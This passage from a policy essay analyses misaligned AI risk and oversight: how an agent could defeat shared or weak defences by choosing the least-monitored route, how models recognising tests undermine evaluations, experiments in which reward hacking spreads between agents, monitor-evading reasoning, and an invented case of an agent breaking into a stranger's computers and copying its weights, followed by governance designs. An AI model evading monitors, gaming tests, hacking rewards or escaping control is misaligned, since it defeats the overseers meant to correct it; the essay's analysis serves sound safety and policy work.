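Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a bad update to a server they share. Each barrier fails in 1 in 100 cases, so this shared cause disables all three in 1 in 1,000. The other failures coincide in fewer than one in a million cases, so they hardly add to the total. All three barriers therefore fail together about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, although each barrier is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth barrier on the same server would barely help.

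Common-cause failures can happen without an adversary, as when the tsunami hit Fukushima. Safety engineers routinely look for them, and can estimate from records of past breakdowns how often one cause will disable several barriers, provided that nothing is working to make this more likely. An AI agent that could do its task better without the barriers might look for a server they share, and the breakdown records would not show how often it would succeed.

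### Random faults and chosen routes

Suppose the agent's work could do harm by 20 routes. The company's defences fail 0.1% of the time on 19 of them and 50% of the time on the last, an old tool that nobody remembered to monitor. A fault that is equally likely to take any route gets through about 2.6% of the time, which is (19 × 0.1% + 50%) ÷ 20. An agent that knows the defences and picks the weakest route gets through 50% of the time.

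A company that went by the average could easily spend its money on the wrong defences. If it made the 19 good defences perfect, the average would fall only from 2.6% to 2.5%, and the chooser's chance would stay at 50%. If it brought the old tool up to the standard of the rest, both figures would fall to 0.1%, and the hazard would no longer gain anything by choosing.

The 2.6% can be wrong even if the agent is not a skilled planner. If it tries routes at random without repeating any, it will reach the old tool on its tenth or eleventh attempt on average, unless somebody stops it first.

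Selection could have much the same effect without any planning, as it does when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. If a developer's training penalises only the harmful acts that the defences catch, about 96% of the acts that escape the penalty will have used the old tool. If the next version of the model repeats what worked, in the same proportions, it will get past the defences about 48% of the time, so one crude round of selection is almost as bad as deliberate choice.

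### What 300 clean tests can show

A company runs 300 tests, and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model misbehaved 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than about 1% of the time.

This is evidence about real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 30 of the 300 tests are informative, and the upper limit on misbehaviour in real use rises to about 10%. If it recognises 99 in 100, only about three are informative, and the company has learned almost nothing. A model that misbehaved in 5% of real tasks would then have an 86% chance of passing all 300 tests, compared with about 1 in 5 million if it could not recognise tests.

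Running more tests of the same kind is a poor remedy, because the company does not know what share of them the model recognises.

### How nuclear security plans for a chooser

Nuclear security starts from the assumption that an adversary chooses how to attack. The IAEA warns in its guide on insiders that their access, authority and knowledge let them select the most vulnerable target and the best time to act, such as during maintenance or while material is being moved. An insider may also tamper with safety or protection equipment to prepare for sabotage. In the example with 20 routes, that person could raise one route's chance of working from 0.1% to 50% before using it.

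The authorities describe such people in the design basis threat, and a plant has to design and evaluate its protection against that description. Planners assume that someone with the listed abilities attacks and ask whether the protection would hold, so they do not need to know how often an attack will happen.

A design basis threat for a coding agent might specify that the model has read the source code of its own sandbox, can wait for a quiet weekend, and runs as 1,000 copies that will act alike without exchanging messages, but cannot use physical force. Testers would then play that model. If they escaped through the old tool, the company would have failed the test, no matter how rarely a random fault would open the same route.

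Planning this way is expensive because every ability on the list requires more protection. Someone also has to decide which abilities are credible. The IAEA expects operators to upgrade their security as insider threats evolve, and an AI company might have to rewrite the description for each new model.

Security planners also want defence in depth, and the IAEA notes that surveillance equipment may itself need protecting. But planners cannot judge the layers by multiplying their failure rates. If the adversary described in the design basis threat could get past three barriers with one password, planners would have to treat them as a single barrier.

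### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments now provide good evidence of a common cause at work among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code that merely satisfied the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' submissions, in most cases with each one labelled as accepted or rejected.

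The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments with somewhat different conditions, so only the large differences mean much.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
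| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Suppose a company gives the same job to three agents as a precaution. If each independently cheats 4% of the time, all three will cheat in about 1 in 16,000 jobs. If each can see the previous agent's work, and the checking program accepts the first cheat, all three will cheat in roughly 1 in 28 (4% × 94% × 94%).

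Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and planted one cheat. Within three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 cheated. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file.

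In one sense, these agents did respond to the defences. The automatic check was meant to enforce standards, but agents treated its approval as permission. Even one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to set off cheating. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team file and no such sentence.

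But the agents do not look much like the adversary a security planner has in mind, who chooses methods to get past the defences. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the result cheated anyway. An agent trying to get past the reviewer would have learned that this method fails. These agents seem to have been following the common practice around them, or using the only method they could see that passed the test.

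The remedies are also ordinary safety engineering. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. In one experiment with a single unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The experiments also give some reason to worry less about using copies of one model to check each other. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers and still caught nearly every cheat, so giving a copy a different job may be enough to make its mistakes differ from theirs. Models also vary in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The researchers planted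 the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages may be very different in ordinary work.

### Low risk because of limited ability

A model can pick the weakest route only if it can find it, and much of the present case for calling the risk low depends on models' limited ability to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skill to do serious harm unnoticed). Others are that severe hidden misalignment is improbable and that the company's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes.

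METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's protections or its alignment training. They did not think the report justified confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

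A model's inability to evade monitoring is a good reason for confidence because it holds whatever the model's goals are. An agent that cannot work out which of the 20 routes is unmonitored will take that route little more often than a random fault would, so a company has some justification for using the 2.6% figure. But that justification will not last as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long after a year. They also find that abilities are getting harder to measure. Avoiding detection is a different skill from completing software tasks, but it would be surprising if models did not improve at it while the length of task they can complete grew tenfold.

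A second METR review, published in November, shows how short the margin can be. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The claims in the risk report may also share a common cause of failure. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If a model recognised the tests, and did worse on those of its abilities and better on those of its alignment, the claims about limited ability and good alignment could fail together. The case would then be weaker than the number of claims suggests, as the defences were weaker than the number of barriers suggested when the barriers shared a server.

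### Models that recognise a test

How often models recognise tests is becoming one of the main uncertainties in judging them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up the British AI Security Institute's incident by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recording how often each tried to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, both newer Anthropic models.

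Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say with confidence how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising that they were being tested. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models.

A test could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of its runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in such runs as important evidence, partly because some models have said during real use that they were in a simulation.

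When GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage of an attack, so it would look as safe as Opus 5.5 in a table of results. If its stated reasons are accurate, its clean record depended on the obstacles. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol reached the last stage in 7% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such obstacles may partly explain why attack rates rose with ability. They acknowledge that stated reasons are weak evidence and often mixed.

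Training may also produce good test results even when the model does not recognise the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If it has, the model would behave well on the kind of task it had practised, and the 300 clean tests would again give the company little evidence about its behaviour on other kinds of task.

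### Do present systems adapt enough to matter?

There is a reasonable case that misaligned AI does not respond to the defences. Vaid's agents copied a method that had just failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great trouble over a scorer that would not have disqualified them, which suggests they understood the defences poorly. Tests can also predict ordinary behaviour quite well. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites a June 2026 study in which OpenAI simulated a model's deployment to predict how it would behave after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 1 in 1,000 might turn out to be 1 in 670 or 1 in 1,500. If models regularly behaved much better in simulation than in use, the errors should have been larger.

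The OpenAI result is reassuring about common faults but much less so about rare ones. The method could not measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day could produce 5,000 cases a day, and an agent might need only one opportunity to do serious damage. The median also provides little information about what a model does only when nobody seems to be watching, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

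Weak adaptation can also be enough to invalidate the arithmetic, as the example of training against an imperfect monitor showed. Vaid describes a similar real case, a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended partly on a monitor reading their reasoning. Under strong training pressure the models kept cheating, but their written reasoning now concealed the intent to cheat. The developers were left with a hazard concentrated where their monitor could not detect it, even though no model had to plan this.

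Part of the disagreement is about the future. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community. It describes the safety community as seeing the 2026 incidents largely as a crisis for alignment, and as expecting alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Someone who doubts that forecast can still accept that today's models react to what they can see of the checks on them, though on present evidence most react clumsily. Their clumsiness is a reason to keep using safety methods for common causes and unreliable barriers, but it does not make the 2.6% figure safe to rely on where one route is much weaker than the others.

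### A result that would change the method

A company could test whether a model takes the defences into account when it chooses how to break the rules. It could build a simulated workplace with 20 routes for breaking them, weaken the defence on one route at random, and let half of the agents come across a document that mentions the weakness. If agents pick routes without regard to the defences, about 10 of every 200 attempts will use the weak one, and seldom more than 17. If the informed agents used it in 60 of 200 attempts while the others stayed near 10, the company would have good evidence that the model chooses its route based on the defences. It should then stop averaging over the routes and plan against a design basis threat.

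The company could run the same comparison with monitoring by changing only what the agents read about when the monitor is on. Vaid's experiments show this kind of design is practical, since several kept the cheat identical and changed one line in the file.

Ordinary incident records could also help show whether the hazard adapts. When engineers repair a sticking valve, the harm from that valve stops and other faults continue at the same rate. If a company closes the old tool and incidents soon rise on the next weakest route, the hazard is probably adapting. The company would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as staff moving the agent's work to another tool.

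A positive result in any of these tests would be hard to explain away, but a negative result is weaker evidence the better a model is at recognising experiments, because a model that suspected a trap might avoid the weak route. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the original incident because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. If testers cannot build a convincing experiment for a model, the company has no grounds for assuming that the model would choose its routes at random.

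## Which part of an agency should be responsible

A developer will often have to act before anyone knows what its model intended, or whether the model chooses how to get around the defences. Somebody has to be in charge in the meantime. If states copied the nuclear arrangements, a case labelled as safety would lead to peer review, one labelled as security to a discreet national investigation, and one labelled as safeguards to binding inspection.

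States can choose the label and the powers separately. They could write a safety treaty with compulsory inspections, for example. But negotiators tend to start from an existing text, and staff who move from an existing department bring its habits with them, so the choice of department would probably have a large influence on the powers and how staff use them.

### How the IAEA divides the work

The IAEA has six departments. Three of them promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and a fourth handles management. Of the other two, one covers both safety and security, and the other covers safeguards.

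It makes some sense to group safety with security and keep safeguards separate. Safety and security specialists advise governments and operators who mostly want the help, and they often work on the same walls, alarms and control rooms. Safeguards inspectors check on governments. In an agency built this way, people who see misaligned AI as a design defect and people who see it as an insider threat would work in the same department, so their disagreement would matter less than the boundary between that department and the inspectors.

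The safety and security department also contains the Incident and Emergency Centre, which takes reports of radiation emergencies at any hour, whether an accident, negligence or a deliberate act caused them. A convention adopted in 1986, after the Chornobyl disaster, requires governments to promptly notify, either directly or through the IAEA, other countries that a release of radioactive material could affect. So the nuclear scheme already has an office that can respond to an emergency before anyone has determined its cause.

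Operators and national regulators can order a reactor to shut down, but nobody at the IAEA can. Its emergency centre passes on warnings and arranges help. Its Board of Governors can call on a state to act, but it normally meets only five times a year. An AI agency that copied the IAEA faithfully would have no power to stop a model.

### An agent on a stranger's computers

Suppose a licensed AI developer rents out an agent that maintains its customers' software. At six on a Friday evening, an engineer notices that the agent has been logging in to the computers of a shipping company in another country. The shipping company is not a customer, and the agent found the password in a customer's files. The engineer stops that agent. An hour later, the logs show that a file about the size of the model's weights has gone to rented servers. The firm that rents them out is based in a third country and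 has not said where the servers are. Another 300 copies of the agent are still working for other customers.

The developer does not know whether the agent sent the file or a thief used the agent's access to send it. The table shows what would happen under five designs for an international agency, assuming each office has the powers of its nuclear counterpart. The last two designs have no exact nuclear counterpart, so states would have to decide their powers.

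| Office in charge | Who hears first? | Who can order a halt? | Who investigates? | Who informs other states? | What could fall between offices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The national safety regulator | The regulator, by suspending the licence | The developer and the regulator | The home government, which has a duty to notify | The copy on the rented servers |
| Security | Police and the national security agency | The home government, on its own territory | Police and intelligence staff | The home government, if it chooses | A fault in training that other developers may share |
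| Verification | The home government, which must tell the inspectors | The home government; the agency's board can only call on it to act | International inspectors | The inspectors, through the board | The reason for the agent's behaviour |
| Fourth department | Specialists in model behaviour | The department, if states agree | The same specialists | The department | Theft or tampering by people |
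| Joint team | One duty desk | An official named in advance | All three offices | The duty desk | Repairs after the team breaks up |

A safety regulator is well placed to deal with the 300 copies. It could suspend the developer's licence that evening without deciding who sent the file. Over the next few weeks, it would ask why the agent could read a password it did not need, and whether training had rewarded it for getting past obstacles. Other developers could learn from the answers. But whoever controls the rented servers has no licence to suspend, and the servers are in a country where the regulator has no authority.

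The duty to notify other states would also be harder to apply than after a reactor accident. Meteorologists can forecast where the wind will carry radioactive material, but a copied model could be anywhere with suitable chips. It would be sensible to warn every country, but a government embarrassed about its leading AI company might delay doing so.

A security office would start with the missing file, because a theft might still be under way. Police could seize servers at home, ask police abroad to do the same, and keep the case quiet to avoid alerting the thief. If there is no thief, secrecy does little good and leaves a second developer with the same fault in its training unwarned. Detectives looking for a person may close the case if they don't find one, as the Belgian authorities did after the sabotage of Doel-4. The first developer might then train its next agent in the same way.

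If a verification office were in charge, the home government would be legally required to tell inspectors that it could no longer account for a model it had declared. The inspectors could examine the traffic records and look for unexplained computing work in other member states. At best they would find the copy, but they still would not know why the agent broke into the shipping company. They would also have trouble if the servers were in a country that didn't belong to the agency.

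A fourth department would have specialists to investigate whether the remaining 300 copies would do the same thing, a question the other offices might neglect. They could replay the agent's work from the moment it found the password, much as Anthropic did with its models after the 2026 incidents. But Anthropic took weeks to reach its conclusions, so the department would have to decide about a halt before its specialists had finished. On Friday evening, nobody could be sure that this was the department to call. If a thief turned out to be responsible, the department would have to hand over the case in the middle of the search.

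With a joint team, the developer would need to make only one call. The duty desk would send the same report to all three offices, and each could start on what it does best: the regulator on the 300 copies, the police on the rented servers, and the inspectors on what other countries had noticed. The IAEA's emergency centre is a partial precedent, though it can't order a halt.

One official on the joint team would need the power to stop the copies without waiting for colleagues to agree, since OpenAI's halt in September was slow even inside a single company. The official would also need permission to stop the copies when they would probably do no damage. Suppose that stopping the 300 copies for the weekend would cost customers $2 million, and that the copies would otherwise have a 1 in 100 chance of doing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so the official should stop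 them, although 99 in 100 such halts would look unnecessary afterwards.

The joint team also has a weakness, which is that its members would go back to their own offices after the emergency, while correcting the agent's training could take months. Someone has to keep the case open during that time and refuse to let the agent back into use until the developer has fixed it.

### What the international proposals would do

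*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor whether states and companies meet them, and share the benefits of AI. None of these tasks is specific to misaligned AI. The paper lists loss of control as one subject for government evaluators, along with dual-use capabilities, effects on society, and the safety and security of the system.

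Belfield calls the agency's standards "safeguards", even when they concern risk assessments or protection against theft, which the IAEA would place under safety or security. This blurs the nuclear categories but could improve on them, because the agency's safety and security rules would come with international monitoring, perhaps including visits to data centres. The IAEA's own safety and security standards have no such monitoring. The agency would monitor individual companies and facilities. Belfield contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would mainly certify whole jurisdictions, as international aviation and shipping bodies do.

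In the invented case, the home government would still do most of the work. Under Belfield's plan, the government might have required a risk assessment before the developer trained the model and independent tests before release. It would also decide whether to halt training that broke the rules. The international agency would check that the government had applied the common standard.

The plan would also put pressure on the country with the rented servers by barring countries without a regime certified by the agency from importing advanced chips. That might persuade a government to join before the incident, but it would not help much on the Friday evening, because the chips already in the country would keep working.

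Monitoring would concentrate on training. One method is to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an unreported training run. Random challenges could easily miss an escaped copy of an AI running on a few chips. Belfield accepts that the plan would be less attractive if huge data centres became less important, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many sites.

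The 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence also treats the problem mainly as one of verification. Its training limits would apply before any of the five offices could act, but the agent in the invented case already exists. If the agreement had allowed the agent's training, the break-in would not breach those limits, and inspectors would need a separate duty to look for the missing copy.

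### What the American proposals would do

Three proposals to regulate advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government can demand.

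| Proposal | Who tests the models? | What could the government require? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but it could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with federal safety standards before a company uses or releases a model |

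None of the three divides responsibility between safety and security the way the nuclear field does. FRONTIER's predecessor, a June 2026 framework, likewise made one set of private verifiers responsible for loss of control, cybersecurity, and biological and other weapons risks, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The July version of FRONTIER, summarized in the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, would require the developer in the invented case to report the loss of control to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control, require no harm. The developer would therefore have to report without waiting to see whether anyone was hurt, whereas California's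 law would often let it wait.

Ordering a halt would be harder, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which has almost the same threshold of casualties and damage as "catastrophic risk" in California's law. One break-in at a shipping company might not meet it, although a capable model loose on unknown servers might. Under the July summary, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, so the Department of Homeland Security could not step in if the Secretary hesitated.

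Limiting such a power makes sense, because a Secretary could otherwise use it to punish a company that had annoyed the president. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. But an order would bind only the developer, so it would stop the 300 copies without affecting the rented servers. The bill would send incident reports to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who asked for them, but not to any foreign government.

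The July version would also have barred states from adding rules on incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in force. That protects Californians if the federal regulator is weak, but a developer might have to report the same incident to both the federal and California governments, under different definitions.

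The MONITOR Act would apply mainly before the invented incident, when the government decided whether to approve the agent for release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of having independent monitors inside AI companies evaluate and report risks. Monitors might have noticed that the agent could read passwords it did not need. Without them, approval would depend on test results, and a model that recognised that it was being tested could have passed.

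The SAFE AI Act has the most to offer against misaligned AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three provisions that bear on it directly:

- Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, when a misaligned model may already have access to the company's own code.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people or companies.
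- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require human oversight and set limits on how fast a developer's models improve.

Under the liability rule, the shipping company could claim for the break-in without proving whether the agent was reckless or badly designed. If a thief had taken the file, the developer might still dispute what happened on the rented servers.

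*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, describes an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That threshold sounds easier to meet than FRONTIER's 50 casualties, though the wording comes from a press release and not a legal definition. Jacobs defended the proposal by pointing to models that had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

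Other American proposals would put different officials in charge. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. This is close to the security design. A 2025 Senate bill would have placed a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). As introduced, the bill would have required officials to analyse signs of scheming and self-replication in the test results.

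Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would have a wider remit than a fourth pillar, because it would police the whole industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to a joint team. It proposes that standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health bodies work together on a scale of hazard levels, modelled partly on the categories for nuclear facilities. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The agencies would set the rules together, but agreeing on a scale does not settle which of them should be called when an incident happens.

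American politicians have therefore proposed something like each of the five designs except international verification. Its absence from domestic laws is unsurprising, since a legislature doesn't usually invite foreigners to check its own government.

### One office or a shared duty

The best argument for making one office responsible is that an AI agent can do a lot while officials decide whose case it is. With one office, the developer knows whom to call, staff practise the same procedure for halting an agent every month, and the public knows whom to blame. When several offices share a duty, each may assume that another has acted.

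However, a single office can be a common cause of failure. Its staff may trust logs that the agent or a thief has altered if they treat every incident as an accident, or never examine the agent's training if they treat every incident as a crime. Giving the office exclusive power makes its mistakes harder to correct. Under the July version of FRONTIER, for example, one official's judgement would determine whether the federal government could use the emergency power.

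An agency can avoid much of this conflict by dividing responsibility by task. One person should be able to order a halt, because delay is harmful and most halts are reversible. Several offices should investigate, because they notice different things and have more time than the person ordering a halt. The home government should not decide alone whether to warn other countries, since it may have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

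An agency modelled on the IAEA should probably give the lead to its combined safety and security department. That department would understand both how developers build an agent and how a company restricts the agent's access, and it could keep a case open until the developer had fixed the problem. Within the department, a specialist team with a protected budget could study models' tendencies. The verification office would have a right to know about every serious incident and to send inspectors to look for missing copies of an agent.

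An obvious objection is that this would put the problem in the department whose nuclear counterpart has the weakest international powers. States would have to add binding duties to report incidents and admit inspectors, and they might well refuse. But nuclear safeguards include binding inspection because a government under suspicion cannot vouch for itself, and the same reason applies when a government may be hiding an escaped model. A treaty could adopt similar binding powers for reporting and tracing without requiring inspectors to certify that any model is aligned.

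National regulators would probably still have to carry out the halts, because governments are unlikely to let an official in Vienna switch off their companies' products. The treaty could require each regulator to keep someone on call with authority to act, and the international agency could test this with unannounced drills.

### Publishing lessons and protecting defences

Offices that share an investigation also have to agree on what to publish. Suppose investigators find that the agent read the password because the developer's monitor did not check one type of file. A safety specialist would want to tell every developer with a similar monitor, but a security specialist would worry that thieves would read the report too. Future models might also learn about the gap, because developers train them on published text.

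Software companies often handle this problem by telling the maker of a flawed program first and publishing the details after a repair. That works well for a missing file check, which an engineer might correct in a day, but less well for a weakness in training that nobody knows how to fix, because the details might never be published.

In the nuclear industry, operators and regulators share detailed reports of unusual events through a restricted system run by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency. The two organisations also publish summaries. An AI agency could do the same. Its restricted system would need good protection, because a collection of every known way around AI monitors would be a target for theft.

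Secrecy would do more harm in AI than these arrangements might suggest, because the public already has reasons to distrust what companies and governments tell it. The advocacy group ARI and other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). Critics have also accused US agencies of revealing very little about how they test frontier models, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), which reports on a lawsuit against the agencies.

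FRONTIER's sponsors faced the same conflict. In a release on the July bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued that a model's escape from its test environment that week "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, describes a confidential channel for incident reports and an exemption from freedom-of-information law for assessment reports and supporting material. Developers would publish a redacted version of their annual audit and send the full one to the regulator. These rules are compatible with the call for openness, because the public can learn that a model escaped without learning how. But they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a redaction is meant to protect a defence or to spare an official embarrassment.

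When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it could comment publicly on withheld examples without revealing them. As a partial remedy, an agency could give an outside reviewer the same access to every serious incident and the right to say when a public report was misleading. The reviewer should not come from the office whose defences failed.

In the invented case, the shipping company should hear on Friday evening which of its systems the agent entered and which password it used. Every government and cloud company should receive the address of the rented servers and a way to recognise the model. Details of the gap in the monitor could go only to other developers at first, with a fixed date for publication. Officials could postpone that date only by giving the outside reviewer a reason.
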